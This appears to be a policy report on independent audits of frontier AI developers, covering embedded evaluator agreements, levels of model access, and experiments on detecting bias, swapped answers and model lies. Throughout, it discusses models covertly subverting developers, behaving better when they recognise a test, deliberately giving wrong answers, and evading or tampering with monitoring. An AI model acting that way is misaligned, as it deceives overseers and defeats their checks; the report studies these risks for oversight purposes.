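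Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance, and METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. These terms are stronger than those of the Frontier Risk Report, which let companies remove any private fact and so gave them far more room to hide embarrassing ones. Anthropic agreed to the terms after negotiations in which it and OpenAI sought much more control.

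Other evaluators have less freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow topic and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
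- The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it may dispute.
- The top tier adds employee-like access. In October, METR was its only member.

Faculty was therefore not yet in the top tier four weeks after Anthropic announced the partnership and compared the firm's access to an employee's. Anthropic said its arrangements with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage. It also told Reuters, in a story The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluator firms while the firms learned how its models worked. Some caution with a new partner is reasonable, but nothing in the September announcement suggested it.

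Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside the largest banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a regulator can compel a bank to cooperate, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even so, this arrangement seems to be the closest any developer has come to the September promises. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October.

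### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary pledges from September. The announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists the resources on offer, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each assessor receives only what it and OpenAI have agreed its task needs, and none receives everything on the list.

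Apollo has the most detailed published terms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes both sides' announcements, reports that Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, by testing four claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
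3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because finding no attempts in the records is reassuring only if OpenAI's monitors would have detected them. The second claim has a similar weakness, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The first claim concerns causes, so Apollo can search the training data and records of OpenAI's interventions for cases where a model earned a better score by misleading someone, even if no one has yet seen the model do so in use. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims.

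OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may speak to. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if anyone not on the approved list approaches the assessors, they have to bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But an employee with a complaint about OpenAI may not want the company to know about the conversation, and METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

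Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, suppose an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test on one checkpoint because it was behind schedule. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement, or it could check the evaluation records and publish the finding if they proved the test was skipped. If OpenAI declined to attest and the records were inconclusive, Apollo could not report what the engineer had said, but it could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

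The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a formal statement is better evidence than a casual remark. Its weakness is that OpenAI also controls many of the records Apollo would need for independent proof. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the company can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

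METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within the run, test checkpoints, and read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

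Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover the right behaviour. It can use selected unreleased models, but it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help debug them and improve alignment. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and it does seem closer to consulting than auditing.

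### The terms compared

| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Rogue deployment by internal agents at four companies | Seven questions about one incident | METR: risks, incidents and practices. Faculty: red teaming, alignment and safeguards | A separate task for each assessor, mainly on alignment and monitoring |
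| Team | METR staff | Two from METR, one from Redwood | Six from METR, with Faculty working separately | Six from Apollo, plus METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | A one-month window, with the report in May | Six days on site over three visits | METR since October; the pledge was for ongoing access | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with more planned |
| Models and records | Most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, private information on use and monitoring | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but not the main model | METR: tools on a par with internal risk teams, but no customer data, privileged material or, normally, architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, data and monitoring records |
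| Access to staff | Staff supplied information and worked with METR on the process | Nine researchers, in some depth | Staff may treat METR's team as colleagues | Apollo: approved employees, and others on request |
| Publication | No company approval, but companies could redact private facts or leave silently | OpenAI could redact private information beyond the general terms | METR: no veto, and narrow redactions that it can dispute. SecureBio: approval needed | Apollo: redactions allowed, and staff statements need attestation or proof. Transluce: nothing on internal-only models |
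| University role | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

### "Employee-like access"

Critics of OpenAI's programme say it falls well short of what Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the company's internal chat. Employees learn a great deal there without having to know what to ask for, while an assessor without access has to request specific documents and may never find out that an important one exists.

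The critics also object that the pilots are short and that the terms differ between assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an independent investigation would not give the company the final say over much of what the assessors examine. Three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls METR's task extremely narrow but considers the collaborations a reasonable first step, and Mowshowitz agrees.

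OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, and Anthropic had said the same in September. But that does not explain OpenAI's narrower terms, because Anthropic had no standards to follow either when it gave METR's team its tools and let staff talk freely with the team. OpenAI may have had better reasons. It took on four organisations at once, and its list of resources includes source code, which could reveal architectural details that Anthropic normally withholds. If it did have better reasons, OpenAI could explain which risks the restrictions address.

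More time and more documents would address several of the complaints, but not Mowshowitz's complaint about scope. None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the first job Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators. Apollo could confirm all four of its claims without learning whether OpenAI had, for instance, released a model before completing a promised review. OpenAI would have to add this assignment to the programme.

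### The absence of universities

None of the announcements names a university as a partner. The outsiders came from nonprofits, specialist research companies and a consulting firm. Academics may have contributed indirectly, through published methods or advice, but no company has announced a place for them on an assessment team.

Part of the reason may be practical. The Hugging Face team started work the day it reached its agreement and returned twice within three weeks, which few people with a teaching timetable could do. It also used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits in six days, 400 times the $1,000 that OpenAI offers an academic through its access programme.

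The investigation also set a useful precedent. METR contracted Greenblatt, a specialist from another organisation, for this one job, and OpenAI accepted the arrangement. A university statistician could join on the same basis to design the sampling of transcripts, or a psychologist could judge whether an agent's reasoning was deceptive. Apollo spent four months at OpenAI, about the length of a university term, so an academic on sabbatical could take part in a similar project from start to finish.

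Confidentiality would be harder to fit into an academic career. METR's embedded team cannot discuss its work at Anthropic even with METR colleagues, and an academic on such a team presumably couldn't discuss it with students or co-authors. Transluce's review of test quality may best suit academic skills, since it resembles the methodology reviews that OpenAI has commissioned from outside experts. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would presumably apply to academics too.

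## What access to a model and its records does an auditor need?

Some of the outsiders who worked with developers in 2026 could test unreleased models, while the Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model. Each kind of access allows tests that would otherwise be impossible, so the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is supposed to establish.

### What each kind of access adds

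*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can test for this by writing several hundred questions about taxes and asking each one twice, once as a user who mentions being conservative and once as a user who mentions being liberal. If the answers lean toward the user's side, the auditor has shown that the chatbot panders. If they don't, the chatbot may still pander in response to questions the auditor didn't ask.

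An auditor can find motives in the chain of thought that don't appear in the answer. For example, a chatbot might write that a conservative user would prefer to hear about spending cuts, then give an answer that looks neutral. The chain of thought can also explain a poor score. An auditor who asks 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses can read the reasoning behind each failure and separate real mistakes from cases where the model withheld the right answer. Only real mistakes suggest that the model is harmless. But the auditor can't treat the chain of thought as a full record of how the model works. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning.

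An auditor who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words doesn't have to estimate rare events by repeating a test. Suppose an AI agent that screens payments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering "approve" to an obvious fraud. An auditor who submits the same payment 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing the mistake (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). An auditor who can see the probabilities submits it once and sees the 0.001 directly. This works best for one-word answers, because a model can phrase something like dangerous advice in too many ways for anyone to add up all their probabilities.

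Activations let the auditor look for the information behind a behaviour. In the pandering example, the auditor could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations alone. If the probe fails, the activations probably don't encode the user's politics, which is better evidence against pandering than a few hundred similar answers. The probe may also just be too crude to detect them. A successful probe is harder to interpret, because the chatbot might encode the user's politics without using them in its answers.

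Full white-box access includes gradients, which measure how a small change to the input or activations would change the output. An auditor looking for a prompt that defeats the safeguards can use gradients to pick the most promising change at each step, while an auditor with black-box access has to use trial and error.

By retraining a copy of a model, an auditor can find abilities that the model has but does not show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models often still have the knowledge needed to answer them. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. An auditor could retrain a copy to stop refusing and then give both versions the same 100 hacking exercises. If the original solves 5 and the copy solves 60, the refusals were hiding most of the ability. The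 auditor would have to leave out retraining examples that teach hacking, since the copy might learn the skill from them.

Training data and internal results help the auditor interpret all of these tests. A model may do well on an exam because the questions were in its training data, and an auditor who can search the data can find those questions and score them separately. Internal results show whether the developer reported only its best runs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a much weaker substitute. For GPT-5, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. With the full internal reports, METR could have checked this.

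Researchers do not always use the colour labels in the same way. Casper and colleagues treat retraining as a white-box technique. Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box if the auditor changes only the training examples, and white-box if the auditor also changes the formula that training optimises. A list of the tests an auditor could run is therefore more informative than the label.

### The case against black-box audits

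Much of the current debate about access goes back to a paper by Casper and colleagues. When they wrote it, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied on black-box access and a little background information. Casper and colleagues mainly argue that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out without further assumptions. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Their guesses are least reliable for unusual failures, such as those caused by a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

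Black-box access also prevents the auditor from testing the parts of a system separately. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request might be a safe model or a dangerous model behind a good filter. The difference would matter if someone stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, find different failures from those found by people writing prompts by hand or with some automated help. These include strings of apparent gibberish that a human would be very unlikely to try. This is their answer to the objection that the tools for studying a model's internals are still immature. They concede that the methods are imperfect, that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly, and that people writing prompts have produced some of the most effective attacks on language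 models.

Attacks developed using a model's weights, known as white-box attacks, can matter even when ordinary users can only type to the model. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model, then tried them on the closed ones. Criminals without special access can therefore benefit from white-box methods. But auditors can borrow attacks from open models in the same way, which weakens the case for giving them the weights.

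The argument for extensive access seems strongest when a developer wants an auditor to certify that a model lacks something, such as the ability to help build a weapon. An auditor who only wants to prove that a fault exists may need much less access. Gender Shades, for example, relied only on outputs.

Most of the evidence for white-box auditing comes from image models and from language models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, as far as they could tell, no external evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs may now come close to such a pilot. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote all three of the main papers (Casper et al., Charnock et al. and Brundage et al.), so they are not independent of one another.

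### Internals or training data?

Developers that will not open both the model and its training data need to know which matters more. Auditors have made some important discoveries from data alone. Casper and colleagues cite two audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and sexual material, including content related to child abuse, that others had overlooked. Records of how a developer chose the people who rated a model's answers could also point an auditor to a probable bias before any testing.

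Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can replace another. They argue that an auditor with the complete dataset but only black-box access to the model would still find some backdoors very hard to detect. This is plausible, since a training set may contain trillions of words and a trigger may look like any other phrase, but they don't support it with a measurement. When a team with both the weights and the data finds a hidden flaw, we can't tell which of the two it needed. A good experiment would give several teams the same model and the same amount of time, with one team given only the internals and another only the data. Goyal, Cen and Ho have tested a related question, whether more test data and computing power can make up for less access.

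### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine these into three levels intended for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with each level including everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Queries, checkpoints, chains of thought, a helpful-only version, and filters the evaluator can switch off | Word probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses, and retraining on the evaluator's own examples | Full activations and gradients, retraining with a custom formula, and direct access to the filters |
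| **Information** | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and details of safeguards | Tool configurations and detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
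| **Suitable for** | A minor update, or a new model with low risk of large-scale harm | A significant jump in capabilities | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |
| **Standard in the EU Code** | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row refers to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not specify what access is appropriate, but it describes three standards that could count. Charnock and colleagues matched their levels to those standards mainly based on what companies had already done. AL1 counts as best practice because several developers already let outsiders query models before release. AL2 counts as the state of the art because companies had provided most of its elements at some point, though not necessarily together.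 For example, OpenAI had let customers retrain models and see word probabilities. AL3 goes beyond any access they found that companies had given.

They acknowledge that the Code is open to other readings and that meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply. The method is also partly circular, because if current practice defines best practice, developers that give only shallow access also keep the standard low. A draft EU rule more directly lists what officials could demand. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, the list includes model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access a developer gives its own employees.

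Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as providing "minimal information" and too little time to design new tests, yet it includes fairly detailed information about safeguards and the same minimum of 20 business days as AL2. AL1 would still be more generous than the access developers have allowed in many evaluations. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today, because companies could manage its security risks with existing contracts and technical controls.

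### AEF-1 and what auditors should disclose

AEF-1 is a 2025 standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and a research group at Princeton University. The European AI Office has endorsed its key provisions. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the main conditions:

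- **Technical access:** at least open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals.
- **Computing power:** enough for the evaluator to explore and repeat tests.
- **Time:** enough for a thorough assessment.
- **Autonomy:** control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

Under AEF-1, the access evaluators need depends on the characteristics they are evaluating. Charnock and colleagues report that it also recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the model's standing instructions, information about its training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can retrain a model, evaluators should be able to retrain it too. That seems like a sensible minimum, because an auditor who can do less than a customer will miss risks that customers can create.

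SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, asks developers for two versions of each model. One is as close as possible to the product the public will use, with the same tools and safeguards, so that SecureBio can test what an ordinary user could get from it. The other has no safety filters or safety training, which lets SecureBio test what someone who defeated the safeguards could get. SecureBio also discloses which versions it had and for how long, and it states in its public report if its access was too limited to assess something relevant.

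A limited evaluation is more useful when the auditor discloses its access and resources. Readers can learn little from a finding of no dangerous capability unless they know whether the auditor spent two days typing questions to the model or two months retraining copies of it. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed template for audit reports, has entries for the level of access and for the time, money and computing power available. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, its tools, the testing methods and the resources among the things assessors increasingly need to disclose.

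Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to evaluators who already have enough access to carry out an evaluation, and does not address who gets that access. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

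The sample is small, and the team chose it from projects with enough public documentation, so it may not be typical. But the finding matters for academics who work through an auditor, because a pharmacologist who writes the questions while the auditor's staff run them is in much the same position as the Kenyan researchers. At a minimum, the pharmacologist would need to see the raw answers and be able to ask for a second run.

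### Why time matters

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, though elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as one week, the same as for Claude Sonnet 4. The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so these evaluators had at most about a quarter of that time.

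An evaluator with a week can run existing tests, but rarely has time to adapt them to the new model, build the software that lets the model use tools, or repeat a test that went wrong. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 50 hacking exercises because it writes its commands in a format that the test software does not accept. An evaluator who notices this on the fourth day may have to report a low score without knowing how capable the model is. With more time, an evaluator can also rerun a test that made the model look more dangerous than it was.

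Sonnet 4.5 had low rates of deception in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. To find out, an evaluator could design more realistic tests, which takes time, or look for signs of recognition in the model's activations, which takes both time and deeper access.

Deeper access can partly compensate for a short deadline. For example, an evaluator who can see the model's word probabilities needs fewer samples. But thousands of pages of internal reports add little if the auditor has only a few days to read them. When time and access are short, France's national AI evaluation institute recommends starting with the decision the evaluation is supposed to inform, according to UK AISI.

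Longer evaluations take up more of developers' staff time and may delay a release. The model can also change during the evaluation, leaving the evaluator testing a version that nobody will use. One solution is for evaluators to build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint, then run the finished tests on the final version. They would still need a few days with the final version, because late training can change a model's behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release.

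In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues could not find any frontier developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. OpenAI's November agreements give Transluce six weeks and Apollo four months. But those projects examine OpenAI's tests, training and internal use of models, and do not show that evaluators now get a month with each new model before release.

### From one model to a whole company

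Even with unlimited access to one model, an auditor would not know whether the company is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an audit can be accurate about what it covered and still mislead people about the company. The auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model has broader permissions. The company may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. A well-protected public product may distract from poor protection of the model weights.

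They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far the public can rely on an audit's conclusion. The access levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what an evaluator can use in a test.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
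| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access, training and testing logs, decision records, past incidents and staff across several departments | Problems outside the sampled areas, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
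| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and surprise visits by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical change is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says, and could report finding no sign of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, compares written rules with records of actual decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one customers are using. The auditor could then report that the company had followed its own release rules.

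Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by early to mid-2026 and AAL-3 no sooner than early 2027. They describe the cost figures as very uncertain.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, though the team's employee-like access probably exceeds what that level requires. It falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic can still withhold some information and METR has no authority to demand it. Apollo's project at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but its scope is too narrow.

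## Can more test data and computing power make up for less access?

When a company refuses to show an auditor a model's internals, the auditor can ask for more test data or computing power instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well this substitution works in three kinds of audit. It works well for measuring bias and only partly for detecting lies. It fails completely when the auditor can see only the model's answers and the company tampers with them.

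### How to measure the trade-off

In these experiments a probe, here a small neural network, does the auditor's work with whatever information the auditor has. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a question, such as whether a reply is a lie, and collect cases with known answers.
2. Choose a combination of three resources: the level of access to the model, the number of queries, and the number of weights in the probe.
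3. Train a probe with only those resources and score it on new cases. Repeat this for every other combination.
4. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like the contour lines on a map.

If an audit with little access and many queries is as good as one with deep access and few queries, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

Only a researcher with every level of access can draw these curves, so an auditor with less access has to rely on curves from other models. The scores also depend on the design of the probe, and a better design might score higher with the same resources.

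### Measuring bias

Suppose a lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, a fairness gap of 0.15. If an auditor estimates the gap at 0.11, the error is 0.04. The mean absolute error is the average size of such errors over many estimates.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with fairness gaps of various sizes and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Among probes with at least 10,000 weights, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

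Ordinary statistics would predict this, because a fairness gap is a difference between groups in a model's outputs. An auditor who counts approvals in 50 queries per group can easily misjudge the gap by 0.10 through chance. With 5,000 queries per group, the typical error falls to about 0.01, still without any need to look inside the model.

### Catching swapped answers

The auditor does need to know that the answers are real. In the second experiment, a dishonest developer answers a query about one case with the model's response to a similar case, for which the model reaches the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

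The measure here is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Probes that received only the model's yes-or-no decision scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or weights they had. Adding the model's confidence score raised the average score by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer closest to the input raised it by another 0.05, to only about 0.69. Hidden layers are the successive stages of a model's internal calculation. That average includes probes that had a single query per model and did little better than chance, but beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

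The access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a variant of the experiment, the developer swapped in the most similar case with the opposite decision, without considering its confidence score. Those cases were borderline, so an auditor could catch nearly all of them from the confidence score alone.

This kind of cheating works only if the developer runs the model for the auditor and knows which queries belong to the audit. Auditors can avoid it by running the model themselves, or make it harder by sending their queries from ordinary customer accounts.

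### Detecting lies

The third experiment used four language models with public weights, ranging from 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged simple statements, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city, after being told either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

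The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| All of the above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| All of the above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A score of 0.90 means the probe ranks one pair in ten wrongly, and 0.98 means one in fifty. The first hidden layer, the one nearest the output, makes by far the biggest difference. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger never raised the score by more than 0.035.

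### A negotiation over access

Suppose a company offers an auditor 3,000 labelled transcripts but no access to the model's internals. With the text alone, the auditor can expect a score of 0.86. If the company also provides word probabilities, which it can summarise in eight numbers per reply, the expected score rises to 0.90. If that is good enough for the audit, the auditor doesn't need to ask for more access.

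If the auditor needs an average of 0.95, transcripts alone won't be enough, because no probe without a hidden layer reached that average even with 3,000 of them. With one hidden layer, 300 transcripts are enough. A second layer would reduce the number to 180, but the auditor should probably ask for the extra 120 transcripts instead, since they are likely to be easier for the company to share.

Giving auditors access to one layer also requires a company to share relatively little. The probes in the study used only 256 numbers per layer for each reply, which a company could calculate without handing over any weights. But a company that calculates the numbers itself could falsify them, as in the experiment with swapped answers.

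The results behind these averages differ widely between models. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without it scored 0.88. For Gemma, both scored 0.93. For Mistral, the 3,000 transcripts scored higher, at 0.88 to 0.85. An auditor can't know in advance which of these models a new one will resemble, so a small trial with one hidden layer would be a sensible first request.

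### When the lies change

These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested the probes on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question or deliberately choosing a wrong answer. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the others. For deliberately wrong answers to dangerous questions, it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

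For probes with access to hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts of the original kind from 100 to 3,000 slightly lowered the average score on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028. Deeper access had mixed effects. It raised the score on Qwen's denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87, but on Llama's wrong answers the probes did best with word probabilities and got worse when they also had access to hidden layers.

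This is probably because the probes learned to recognise something other than lying. To obtain the hidden layers, the researchers reran each transcript through the model with the instruction to deceive included, so the layers may contain traces of that instruction. A chatbot that misleads a customer without being told to would leave no such trace. The figures of 0.92 and 0.98 may therefore overstate how much a hidden layer would help in a real audit.

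The study may also understate the value of data. The 3,000 transcripts for each model covered only about 300 different statements, so most of the extra data repeated the same material. An auditor who can choose should ask for a greater variety of lies before asking for more transcripts of the same ones.

The results on bias and swapped answers are even further from a real audit of a frontier model, because they come from models with only five inputs and 865 weights. The fairness results also use the best of 64 runs, so an auditor who trains one probe should expect somewhat larger errors. I trust the general pattern, that the value of access depends on the question, much more than any particular estimate of how much data or computing power makes up for less access.

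### What computing costs in a real audit

In this study, "compute" means the number of weights in the probe, not a laboratory's computing budget. Even the largest probes were tiny. In a real audit, most of the computing goes into running the model under test and reading its output.

The amount of computing power used to run a model can change its test results. The UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes tests of AI agents on hacking tasks, with a limit on the tokens used per task. The best models could usually complete tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when the limit was 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when it was 50 million. An auditor who could afford only the lower limit would have reported that the models were much less dangerous. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores across a range of computing budgets,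 and warns that an apparent plateau may only reflect a time limit. Some subjects don't need a large budget, though. AISI found that on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

Published costs vary enormously:

| Work | What the money paid for | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Phantom Gains* | Three audits of whether models had improved themselves | $1,465 |
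| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine sets of agent tasks, once each | About $40,000 |
| The same, eight times over | Enough repeats to measure reliability | About $320,000 |
| *Improving Evaluation Realism* | Automated audits for one research project | About $160,000 |
| Hugging Face investigation | AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts | About $400,000 |

The leaderboard figures come from the EvalEval Coalition's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Repeating the tests is expensive but important. In one example cited there, an agent scored 60% on a single run but only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

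*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used AI models both to conduct the audits and to judge the transcripts. One comparison cost $12,800, although it repeated only the judging and not the audits.

Auditors can estimate much of this cost in advance. Each of the three main audits in *Phantom Gains* (2026) used 1,163 problems, with 128 answers per problem at each of four checkpoints, or about 600,000 answers. The three audits together produced 2.4 billion tokens at roughly $0.60 per million. They would have cost about $183,000 with Claude Opus 4.1, an older commercial model that charges $75 per million output tokens. The choice of model can therefore affect the budget more than the design of the test does.

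Developers often cover these costs with free credits. METR (2026) disclosed that illicit use had consumed about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. It failed to notice partly because its normal work uses so many tokens.

Money may not be enough if the developer limits how fast an auditor can use the model. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that during the Hugging Face investigation, the team repeatedly asked OpenAI for a higher limit, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At an ordinary customer's limit, the team probably could not have analysed the transcripts in six days.

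### What a university team can do with little access

A university team that can only query a public model should choose questions it can answer from the model's outputs. For example, it could test whether a chatbot gives men and women different medical advice, and collect enough answers to measure a small difference. It would learn much less by trying to determine from the text alone whether the chatbot internally represented its advice as wrong.

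Even this may strain an academic budget. The usual $1,000 in research credits would cover two of the three *Phantom Gains* audits at their original price, but not the most expensive run of GAIA, a popular test of AI agents, which cost $2,829. Teams can save money by testing fewer items. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers have cut the computing for some question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. But smaller tests would not suit an auditor looking for a rare failure.

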